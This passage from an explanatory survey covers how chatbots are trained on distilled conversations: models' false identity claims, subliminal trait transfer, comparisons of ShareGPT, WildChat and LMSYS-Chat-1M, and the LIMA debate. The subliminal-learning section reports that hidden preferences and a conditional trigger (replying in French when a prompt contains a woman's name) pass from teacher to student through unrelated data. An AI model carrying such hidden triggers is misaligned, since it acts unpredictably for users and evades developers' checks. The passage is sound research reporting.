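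### How common identity confusion is

Li and colleagues asked 27 models 77 questions about their identity, and seven gave false information about themselves. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, had earlier appeared to name OpenAI as its developer, but in this test it answered every question correctly with the same prepared statement. The researchers also surveyed 208 people and found that identity errors reduced trust more than faulty logic or inconsistent answers did. Some respondents suspected plagiarism.

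The researchers concluded that the confused models were hallucinating and were not copies of other models, because their answers differed in wording and in the mix of parts of speech. These differences are good evidence against simple rebranding, in which a company puts its own name on someone else's model. But they don't rule out training on another model's answers. Vicuna's wording also differs from ChatGPT's, although ChatGPT wrote most of the text Vicuna was fine-tuned on.

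Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tried to use false identity claims as a measure of copying. They asked questions designed to get past a model's usual answer about itself, and counted how often it claimed to be another known model. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao-Pro gave almost none. The researchers also compared base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions:

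| Model | False claims, base version (percent) | False claims, instruction-tuned version (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.8 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 16.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 28.8 | 8.2 |

Lee and colleagues interpret base models' higher scores as a sign that they contain more distilled material. However, an instruction-tuned model has had all of its base model's training and more, so it can't have learned from less copied text. More likely, the later training taught the model its name. A low score may therefore mean that a developer trained the model's identity carefully, even if it also used a lot of another model's output.

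Identity confusion was still common in 2026. *Just Ask*, published that January, found that 11 of 41 models named another developer as their own, most often OpenAI. In August, *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) reported results for 16 models, each tested in 90 or 120 conversations with indirect questions about its origin. The share of conversations with a direct false claim ranged from zero to 82 percent. The models most often named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

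Newer versions did much better than older ones in that study. The rate fell from 61 percent for Kimi-K2.5 to 11 percent for Kimi-K2.6, and from 74 percent for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14 percent for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suspect that stronger identity training explains the improvement. They caution that their results can't establish which models learned from which. They also caution that another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged all the responses, and their manual check found that it sometimes confused direct false claims with hedged ones. The questions were meant to cause errors, so people who just ask a chatbot its name will see far fewer.

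### Traits passed through unrelated data

Refusals and false names are visible in the training text, so a developer can search for them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a student model can also pick up a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed everything except numbers and fine-tuned a student on what remained. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

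The effect depended on the two models sharing a base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, notes that the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the student has parameters θ and the teacher has θ + d, where d is a small change that includes the love of owls. On the training prompts, their outputs differ by about Jd, where J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. If training minimises the squared difference between the outputs, the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJd. The dot product of this step with d is proportional to |Jd|², which can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher's parameters, or at least not away from them, whatever the prompts are about. A student with a different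 base model has different parameters and a different J, so the argument no longer holds.

Later experiments mostly support this condition but make it less absolute. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find some transfer between different small models. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference:

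| Relation of teacher to student | Runs that beat every control (percent) | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters and order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

The way a student is fine-tuned may matter too. Nief and colleagues found the effect only with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, as the Vicuna team did. Tang and colleagues, however, observed transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small Pythia model. Even with LoRA, the effect was fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the share of a Qwen model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to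 50.4 percent, but only to about 13 percent when they removed the system prompt used in training.

Subliminal learning therefore probably contributed little to Vicuna, because its teacher had a different base model. The text of the conversations explains its refusals more simply. Some doubt remains because Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, even after filtering. Ordinary text, such as ShareGPT's conversations, can carry many more hints about a preference than numbers can.

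The risk is greater for a developer who trains a new model on answers from another version of the same base model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model further on counting letters, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A second copy of the original model, fine-tuned on those answers, counted letters correctly 59.8 percent of the time, up from 27.3 percent. In another experiment, the teacher model had learned to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student model trained only on number sequences from the teacher replied in French to 23.5 percent of prompts with a woman's name and to none with a man's name.

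## How ShareGPT compares with other training sets

In 2023, Wang and colleagues got better average results from ShareGPT than from any other single data set they tried. That lead depended on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judged the answers. On tests with fixed answers, a set of worked reasoning examples did better than ShareGPT. Researchers have since collected much larger sets of real conversations with the users' consent. Chatbots trained on one of these sets, WildChat, have done better than those trained on ShareGPT in several tests.

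### Twelve data sets, one base model

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-13B separately on each of twelve data sets. Three came from academic language tasks, including a chain-of-thought set, whose answers include step-by-step reasoning. People wrote two more from scratch, including Open Assistant, for which volunteers wrote both the users' messages and the assistant's answers in many languages. OpenAI's models generated another six, and ShareGPT was the twelfth. The researchers also combined four human-written sets into a human mixture, then added ShareGPT, GPT4-Alpaca and a set of programming examples to make a full mixture.

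GSM consists of school math problems. TydiQA has questions in 11 languages, each with a passage that contains the answer. The HumanEval column shows the chance that at least one of ten attempted programs works, and the AlpacaEval column shows the win rate against text-davinci-003.

| Training data | AlpacaEval | MMLU | GSM | Big-Bench Hard | TydiQA | HumanEval | Average | Average without AlpacaEval |
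|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA-13B) | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – | 33.6 |
| ShareGPT | 70.5 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 42.0 | 36.3 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 63.1 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 37.6 | 32.5 |
| Open Assistant | 58.1 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 36.9 | 32.6 |
| Chain-of-thought | 6.0 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 33.9 | 39.5 |
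| Flan V2 (academic tasks) | 3.2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 29.8 | 35.1 |
| Human mixture | 35.0 | 50.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 39.2 | 40.1 |
| Full mixture | 56.5 | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 45.2 | 42.9 |

ShareGPT produced the highest average score of the twelve datasets tested individually. Fine-tuning on it improved the base model's results on every benchmark except TydiQA. The number of correct answers on GSM rose from 29 to 54 out of 200, presumably because ChatGPT often explains its steps.

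Some of these gains depend on how the researchers ran the test. The MMLU column gives scores for prompts without worked examples. With five examples in the prompt, LLaMA-13B scored 46.4 and the ShareGPT model 47.7, so the gain shrank from 7.0 points to 1.3. This fits the view that fine-tuning mostly made the model better at multiple-choice questions. On HumanEval, the ShareGPT model did no better than LLaMA when it had only one attempt. Its score on Big-Bench Hard fell from 37.1 to 23.1 when the prompt asked for an answer without reasoning, perhaps because it gave explanations where the test expected a word or two.

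### How one column changes the ranking

AlpacaEval is one of six tests, but it has a large effect on the average because its scores vary so much. Across the twelve sets, AlpacaEval scores range from 3 to 71, while MMLU scores range from 30 to 51. ShareGPT beat the chain-of-thought set by 64.5 points on AlpacaEval, which raises its average by almost 11 points relative to that set.

Without that column, the chain-of-thought set comes first and ShareGPT second, while GPT4-Alpaca and Open Assistant fall below the base model. Excluding TydiQA as well puts ShareGPT ahead of the chain-of-thought set again, by about a quarter of a point.

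Whether the average should include AlpacaEval depends on what the model is for. The chain-of-thought model won only 6 percent of its AlpacaEval comparisons, and the answers in its training data average just 53 tokens. Few people would want it as a general assistant, even though it solved more mathematics problems than the ShareGPT model. The model trained on the full mixture has the highest average with or without AlpacaEval, which makes it the safest choice for a model with many uses. However, its AlpacaEval win rate was 14 percentage points lower than that of the model trained on ShareGPT alone.

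LLaMA-65B shows the problem even more clearly:

| Training data | Average of six tests | Without AlpacaEval | Without AlpacaEval and TydiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA-65B) | – | 54.1 | 53.4 |
| ShareGPT | 56.3 | 52.8 | 58.1 |
| Human mixture | 53.6 | 55.6 | 55.0 |
| Full mixture | 56.7 | 55.7 | 55.5 |

ShareGPT is a close second in one column, worse than no fine-tuning in the next, and clearly the best in the last. Wang and colleagues also calculated an average that includes alternative versions of each test, such as MMLU with and without worked examples. On that average, ShareGPT scores 48.1 and the full mixture scores 47.0. Which of these two sets is better at this size therefore depends on the tests used.

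### Why the multilingual score fell

Training on ShareGPT lowered the TydiQA score by 12.7 points for the 13B model and by 25.2 points for the 65B model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models lost some of their ability in other languages because many of the data sets contain little or no multilingual text. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) classified 92 percent of the turns in one copy of ShareGPT as English.

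Other results in the comparison don't fit this explanation well. Dolly, a set written entirely in English by employees of the software company Databricks, raised the 13B model's score to 46.5. Open Assistant lowered it to 33.4, although almost half of that set is in other languages.

Answer length may matter more. TydiQA uses F1, the same measure of word overlap as Qasper, so extra words lower the score. If the reference answer is one word, a model that replies with just that word scores 1, while a model that puts it in a ten-word sentence scores 0.18. ChatGPT scored 51.9, below the 56.8 of the LLaMA-65B base model, though it was probably better at most of the languages.

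Length can't fully explain the drop, because Alpaca and Baize have short answers and also lowered the score by about 10 points or more. A test that checked only whether the correct answer appeared somewhere in the reply would help separate forgetting from wordiness. The loss is avoidable, since the 13B model trained on the full mixture, which includes ShareGPT, scored 45.6, slightly better than the base model.

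### What the expert raters compared

Much depends on GPT-4's verdicts, so it is useful to compare them with human judgments. Wang and colleagues recruited 18 expert raters, all researchers at the Allen Institute for AI or students at the University of Washington, to judge answers to 332 instructions. The raters could look things up while they worked. In a check on 119 examples, two raters agreed 84 percent of the time on whether an answer was acceptable.

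The raters saw answers from ChatGPT, from a 65B model trained on the human mixture, and from 7B and 65B models trained on the full mixture. They did not rate a model trained only on ShareGPT, so the study can't confirm ShareGPT's first place on AlpacaEval.

The experts preferred the 65B model trained on the full mixture to the one trained on the human mixture. The only difference between the mixtures is that the full one adds three sets with answers from OpenAI's models. ShareGPT is the largest of the three, with about 169,000 examples compared with 52,000 and 20,000, and has the longest answers. It probably accounts for much of the preference, though the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

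### LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat

Two groups began collecting conversations in April 2023 through chatbots they ran themselves, so they could ask for permission and record which model had answered.

LMSYS gathered LMSYS-Chat-1M on its free website, where visitors could talk to one of 25 models or compare two side by side. Visitors didn't have to register, but they had to accept terms of use that allowed LMSYS to release their conversations. In five months, the site collected a million conversations from about 210,000 IP addresses. LMSYS tried to remove conversations containing personal information but kept unsafe conversations for safety research.

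Most of the answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from models weaker than the best of the time. The site's default model was Vicuna, which was trained on ShareGPT conversations. Its 13B version accounts for 490,712 of the conversations, almost half the set, compared with 7,304 for GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues consider the users' messages valuable on their own, because a developer can have a better model answer them again. Some of the messages appear to come from scripts that sent many near-identical prompts built from one template.

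To collect WildChat, Zhao and colleagues offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face. Users had to accept an agreement on how the researchers would collect, use and share their data. A second window then asked them to confirm that the researchers could publish it. This is clearer consent than ShareGPT's users gave. The researchers used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, and replaced IP addresses with codes.

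Zhao and colleagues compared the collections, counting a ShareGPT copy in pieces, as before:

| | ShareGPT copy | Open Assistant | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 94,145 | 46,283 | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| Rounds per conversation | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Tokens per user message | 94 | 33 | 70 | 296 |
| Tokens per answer | 348 | 212 | 216 | 441 |
| English (percent of turns) | 92 | 56 | 78 | 53 |

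The topics also differ. Most of the questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M are about programming and software. In a sample of WildChat's English conversations, 62 percent were requests for creative writing or help with writing, and only 7 percent were about code. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for browsing both sets, identifies a cluster of WildChat users who wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney and a cluster of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

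Zhao and colleagues also tested how well each set covers the others. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the opening user messages from one set and measured how well it predicted those from another. The model trained on WildChat predicted ShareGPT's and Open Assistant's messages better than any other model except the one trained on the set being tested.

The first WildChat release ends in April 2024, and an enlarged version, WildChat-4.8M, continues to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily traffic late in that period, and much of that traffic doesn't look like conversation. The study avoids most of it by using only conversations from before September 2024. Developers who train on the enlarged version have the same reason to check the later months.

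### Training Llama 2 on the newer collections

Zheng and colleagues compared the two models they had trained on parts of LMSYS-Chat-1M, mentioned earlier for their MMLU gains, with Vicuna-7B v1.5, which has the same Llama-2-7B base:

| Training data | Tokens | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-2-7B) | 0 | 42.4 | 3.95 |
| 39,000 upvoted conversations with open models | 19M | 45.0 | 5.86 |
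| 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | 33M | 47.7 | 6.03 |
| ShareGPT (Vicuna-7B v1.5) | 370M | 49.8 | 6.17 |

The researchers concluded that LMSYS-Chat-1M's prompts are about as good as ShareGPT's, and that the answers from open models are worse. The evidence for the second point is thin. The two LMSYS models differ by only 0.17 points on MT-Bench, and the researchers describe a gap of about the same size, between the better model and Vicuna, as slight. The unequal token counts also make the comparison less clear. Many of the open models' answers probably imitated ChatGPT anyway, since the most used open model on the site was Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations.

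Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test with WildChat. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the conversations collected up to 16 July 2023, using Vicuna's code and settings. Their model, WildLlama, scored 6.35 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.13 for Vicuna-7B. WildLlama's lead was larger on follow-up questions (5.90 to 5.57) than on opening questions (6.80 to 6.68). When GPT-4 compared the two models' answers directly, WildLlama won 31 percent of the time, lost 20 percent and tied the rest. MT-Bench has too few questions to establish which dataset is better, but WildChat was at least as good as ShareGPT for training this model.

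### Comparisons on Llama 3

Later studies used AlpacaEval 2.0, which replaces text-davinci-003 with GPT-4 Turbo as the reference model. A much stronger opponent makes the win rates far lower than in 2023. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, list these scores for Llama-3-8B:

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 4.51 |
| UltraChat | 6.20 |
| ShareGPT | 9.13 |
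| WildChat | 14.62 |

ChatGPT wrote both sides of the conversations in UltraChat, so this dataset shows what happens when no real user is involved. But the scores in the list don't come from a single controlled experiment. Zhu and colleagues trained the ShareGPT model themselves, while their WildChat score matches one from an earlier study to the second decimal place. Their UltraChat score is 6.20 in one table and 8.29 in another.

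That earlier study, by Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, is the better comparison because the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on all the sets themselves:

| Training data | Conversations | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected | MMLU | GSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 208,000 | 8.29 | 5.44 | 65.2 | 50.6 |
| ShareGPT | 112,000 | 9.73 | 7.20 | 66.0 | 48.7 |
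| WildChat | 652,000 | 14.62 | 10.58 | 66.0 | 48.8 |

WildChat's lead over ShareGPT on AlpacaEval is too large to be due to chance in the selection of questions, but the two models are nearly equal on MMLU and GSM. UltraChat comes last on AlpacaEval and first on GSM. As in 2023, scores differ much more between data sets on the judged test than on the tests with fixed answers.

### Answer length, size and teacher

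WildChat's answers are longer than ShareGPT's, and judges tend to favor longer answers. Correcting for length only changes WildChat's win rate from 1.47 to 1.50 times ShareGPT's. Longer training answers may still help by including more explanation. But UltraChat's answers are also slightly longer than ShareGPT's, and training on them produced a weaker chatbot.

WildChat also had almost six times as many conversations in that test. Du, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *ReSURE*, made a fairer comparison by using 20,000 training samples as standard. They started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant, so their results show what each set does to a finished chatbot:

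| Further training on | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.13 |
| ShareGPT | 6.08 |
| Open Assistant | 6.20 |
| UltraChat | 6.68 |
| WildChat | 7.14 |

WildChat's advantage therefore doesn't depend on its size. ShareGPT did the most damage here, although it had turned base models into good assistants in 2023. Du and colleagues suspect that inconsistent style or conflicting examples caused the damage. The ShareGPT model scored 7.83 when they gave less weight to examples that the model predicted unusually poorly, so a minority of the examples may have caused most of the harm.

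GPT-4o and a reward model, which scores answers as people might, had also graded samples of the conversations. These grades put UltraChat in the top group and WildChat in the middle group with ShareGPT. The training results don't follow that order, which is a reason to test a data set by training on it.

The teacher model is the other likely cause. GPT-4 answered about 24 percent of the conversations in the first full WildChat release, but its share of ShareGPT is unknown. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, replacing text-davinci-003's answers in the Alpaca data with GPT-4's raised the trained model's AlpacaEval win rate from 21.9 to 63.1 percent, though the new answers were also much longer.

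For *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) had more than 50 open models answer the prompts in WildChat. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 250,000 conversations from each of six teacher models.

| Teacher | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | MT-Bench | MMLU-Pro (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.0 | 6.86 | 30 |
| Jamba Mini 1.5 | 25.1 | 6.05 | 29 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 24.9 | 6.23 | 31 |
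| Llama 3.1-8B | 21.1 | 6.26 | 33 |
| Qwen2-7B | 17.3 | 6.03 | 30 |
| Command R+ (104B) | 13.4 | 6.05 | 32 |

These scores aren't comparable with Xu and colleagues' because they come from a different judge, GPT-4o-mini. Changing the teacher moved the AlpacaEval score in the table by almost 28 points, while WildChat and ShareGPT differ by only 5 in the earlier study, so even a modest difference between the teachers could account for WildChat's lead. The teacher hardly affected the MMLU-Pro score, which again suggests that fine-tuning on conversations has more effect on how a model answers than on its knowledge.

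A larger teacher isn't necessarily better. The largest of the six teachers produced the student with the lowest AlpacaEval score, well below that of the student taught by an 8B model. A teacher's strengths also don't reliably carry over to its student. Feuer and Hegde compared Qwen2.5-72B with Llama 3.3-70B on six benchmarks, then compared their students. The better teacher had the better student on only half of them, no better than chance. Mixing answers from several teachers didn't help either.

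They also tested the effect of length by cutting Qwen's conversations to the maximum that Llama 3.3-70B could handle. The average over nine benchmarks rose slightly, from 0.400 to 0.404. Qwen's success therefore didn't come from its longest conversations, but the test doesn't show whether ordinary answers benefit from a few hundred extra tokens.

### Real questions with newer answers

By 2024, models trained on synthetic data had outscored those trained on ShareGPT or WildChat on AlpacaEval. Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3's chat models only the marker that opens a user's turn. The models generated a plausible user question and then answered it. Llama-3-8B scored 25.1 after training on 300,000 filtered examples from the 70B model, compared with 14.6 after training on WildChat and 9.7 on ShareGPT. Its GSM score was no better than those of the other two models, and its MMLU score was almost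 2 points lower.

This doesn't prove that invented questions are better than real ones, because the answers came from a newer teacher. Feuer and Hegde's results suggest that old questions remain useful when a good current model answers them. They combined 246,750 WildChat conversations, answered by Qwen2.5-72B, with about 120,000 examples of multiple-choice questions and algebra. Llama-3.1-8B did better on average after training on this mixture than after training on the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 mixture, which is about two and a half times as large. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU's supplementary training set, so they may have helped on tests in that format.

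## How many conversations are needed, and which ones

Most of Vicuna's training data seems to have added little to its skill as a chatbot, since training on just 3,000 conversations selected by Zheng and colleagues gave almost the same MT-Bench score as training on the full set. Perhaps a base model needs only a few examples to learn how to chat, or perhaps the selected conversations were much better than the rest. There is evidence for both.

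### A thousand examples and no teacher model

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued for the first explanation in *LIMA*. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here, the step that turns a base model into an assistant) teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough.

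To test this, they fine-tuned LLaMA-65B on 1,000 examples with about 750,000 tokens in total, less than a sixth of the Vicuna team's small set. People had written all the answers:

| Source | Examples | Average answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 400 | About 525 |
| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |
| Stories from a Reddit writing forum | 150 | 274 |
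| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 92 |

The researchers wanted varied questions but answers in a uniform style. From Stack Exchange, for example, they took the top answer to a popular question only if it had a score of at least 10, was between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long, and was not written in the first person.

Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 58 percent with Google's Bard and 65 percent with text-davinci-003. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA-65B model trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves. They acknowledge that the people who wrote the training prompts had been in contact with those who wrote the test prompts, so the two sets may be similar.

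Smaller experiments with LLaMA-7B tested what makes a good training set, with ChatGPT grading the answers from 1 to 6. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to sixteenfold did not improve the grades. Dropping the quality filters lowered them by half a point. Training on wikiHow, where the answers are good but every question is about how to do something, also gave worse results than training on the more varied Stack Exchange questions, though the two sites differ in other ways.

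LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no follow-up questions, and in six of ten test conversations the model stopped following the user's request within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 conversations with several turns and retrained the model from the start. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2 to 76.1 percent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. The test was small, with ten conversations per model, but the improvement was large. Vicuna's 125,000 conversations were probably far more than it needed to learn how to handle follow-up questions.

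### Which tokens fine-tuning changes

LIMA's success is indirect evidence, because a model could learn new abilities from 1,000 examples too. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for changes in the answers themselves. They had a fine-tuned model write an answer, always choosing the most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the fine-tuned model had chosen.

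Across 1,000 test questions, 77.7 percent of the tokens from Llama 2's 7B chat model matched the base model's top-ranked token, and 92.2 percent were among its top three. Results were similar for Vicuna-7B v1.5 and a fine-tuned Mistral model. For all three models, only about 5 to 8 percent of tokens fell outside their base model's top three.

Those tokens were mostly words that set the tone or organise an answer, such as "However" and "Here", or words that begin a refusal, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Most words that carried facts had not changed. In one example, the base model already ranked the correct key word, "Chihuahua", first. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on.

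This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, but the test favours the base model, which always continued text that the fine-tuned model had written. At the reported rates, a 200-token answer contains about 45 tokens that were not the base model's first choice, including about 16 that were not in its top three. Writing on its own, the base model would diverge from the answer at the first of these tokens and might never return to it. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compare this to chess, where a weak program may agree with a strong one on 95 percent of moves but the other 5 percent may be the hard ones to find.

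Lin and colleagues also tried to get a base model to chat without any training. They put a description of a helpful assistant and three example answers before the user's question, about 1,000 tokens in all. Each example opened by engaging with the question, gave details in a list and closed with a summary. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and ChatGPT graded their safety:

| Model | Average score |
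|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B with a bare template | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7B with plainly written examples | 3.18 |
| Llama-2-7B with the description and three styled examples | 4.33 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 4.46 |

A prompt thus achieved most of what fine-tuning on 125,000 conversations had. With Mistral-7B, a stronger base model, the prompted version scored 4.63 and the developer's fine-tuned version scored 4.44. Much of the improvement came with the styled examples. GPT-4 is known to give higher scores to detailed, well-organised answers, so the scores may overstate how much more useful the replies became. Lin and colleagues still recommend fine-tuning for programming, mathematics and software agents.

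### Training on answers without questions

Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA's answers with the questions left blank. The resulting model won 43.3 percent of comparisons with a model trained on both the questions and the answers, where 50 percent would mean equal quality. The base model, without fine-tuning, won 2.4 percent.

The base model had apparently learned to match questions with answers in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues paired each question with its own answer and with the answer to a different question. The base model gave the right answer a higher probability 80.4 percent of the time, and the fine-tuned model 77.4 percent. A base model may still not reply, because another question or a stray web heading can be more probable than either answer. Training on answers without their questions makes answers in general more likely, and the model then uses what it learned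 in pretraining to favour the one that fits the question.

Very narrow data had a similar but weaker effect. After training on 571 poems, Llama-2-7B could answer ordinary questions in prose and won 22.9 percent of its comparisons. After training on mathematics problems, it won 23.7 percent. Training on chess games did not help, because the model then answered almost everything with chess moves.

The researchers even produced a crude assistant with no training at all. They multiplied the base model's probability for each possible next token w, given the text x so far, by a number from three handwritten rules:

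p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rules gradually raise the probability of ending the answer, lower the probability of words already used, and change the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. The combination won 24.4 percent of its comparisons with the fine-tuned model, and dropping any one rule reduced this to between 10 and 16 percent. Even 24.4 percent is far from 50 percent, and the researchers had adjusted the rules on practice questions, but no rule contains any information about what the user asked.

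Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, found something similar with an older model, T5, on academic language tasks. Models trained on task descriptions that gave only the permitted answers did about as well as models trained on the full descriptions. With little training data, a fine-tuned model gave the exact answer 43 percent of the time, compared with 42.6 percent for random guessing and 30 percent for the model before fine-tuning. Nearly all the improvement could therefore have come from learning what an answer should look like.

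Tests like these are becoming harder to interpret because many developers now include instructions and chat transcripts in pretraining data. A base model already trained on thousands of conversations will need few examples to start answering, but this is weak evidence of what it learned from ordinary text. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated their experiments on an early OLMo model, whose developers had not deliberately included such data, and got similar results.

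### What a few examples don't teach

The forum post *MetaAI: less is less for alignment* calls the LIMA paper misleading. A comment in the same discussion, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, points out that the paper reports no standard benchmarks, and takes this as evidence against the claim that a small fine-tuning set is enough. The commenter concedes that "enough" is undefined and that a model that responds safely 80 percent of the time might qualify. Missing results are weak evidence, but others have since run the benchmarks.

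In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On new mathematics problems of the same kind, the LIMA model got 14.7 percent right and the mathematics model 46.5 percent. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA model's in 84.4 percent of cases and the mathematics model's in 0.24 percent. Comparisons by a judge, like those in the LIMA study, can therefore miss a large difference in ability.

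They also varied the number of examples in mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that require several steps. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would raise the score by a factor of about 1.6. Mistakes in format had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but mistakes in reasoning continued to decline up to the full set of several thousand.

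These results are evidence against the claim that a small set is enough for every task, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning creates new abilities. The mathematics examples came from the same collection as the test and used the same layout, so they may have taught the model to apply methods it already knew. Performance could improve with more data whether the model was learning new methods or learning when to use familiar ones.

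*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tries to separate the two by isolating the part of fine-tuning that affects only the final choice of words. Adding this part to a 7B base model removed all the toxic output measured on ToxiGen, but raised accuracy on mathematics problems only from about 4 to 14 percent, less than the fully fine-tuned model achieved. By this account, cautious phrasing is superficial, while mathematical reasoning is only partly so.

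Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, think that much of the dispute comes from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They propose measuring how much information someone has to add to a model to reach a given score:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given a model with parameters θ

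The program may contain training examples, changes to the parameters or a prompt, so the measure can be used to compare the experiments of Zhou, Lin and others. Nobody can calculate the exact length of the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, were enough to get strong results from a recent model.

Their comparison of training stages gives some support to both sides. Models with only pretraining could reach high scores, but this could take megabytes or gigabytes of added information. After the developers' own fine-tuning and later training, reaching the same scores took several orders of magnitude less information. Later training can therefore be very valuable even if most of the ability was already present, because it makes that ability easy to use.

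Many developers now fine-tune a model on examples and then train it with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that a 1B OLMo model learned the required format from a minimal set of examples, and that its reasoning then improved through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct final answers. The experiment covered only one small model. The method also needs questions with answers that a program can check, which most ShareGPT requests, such as help with a cover letter, don't have.

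Consistent with this, Vicuna's MMLU score kept rising after its MT-Bench score had levelled off. A developer who wants a pleasant chatbot needs far fewer conversations than one who also wants higher test scores.

### How to choose the conversations

If a few thousand examples are enough for chat, a developer can be selective. Zheng and colleagues kept one segment from each of 3,000 clusters of longer GPT-4 conversations. If two hundred people had asked for similar cover letters, this method might keep only one of their conversations. ShareGPT's records don't include the model's name, so the researchers must have identified GPT-4's answers in some other way.

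The selected segments average 4.0 rounds, against 2.9 in the full set, but their answers are slightly shorter, at 343 tokens against 373. Longer answers therefore don't explain why so few conversations did so well. The better teacher, the extra rounds and the variety could each have helped, but the experiment can't separate them because it doesn't test 3,000 random conversations or 3,000 from GPT-3.5.

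Other methods score each example. Du and colleagues distinguish those that ask ChatGPT for a grade, those that train a model to grade, and those that use a simple measurement such as the model's loss on the example.

DEITA, the method in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), combines several of these ideas:

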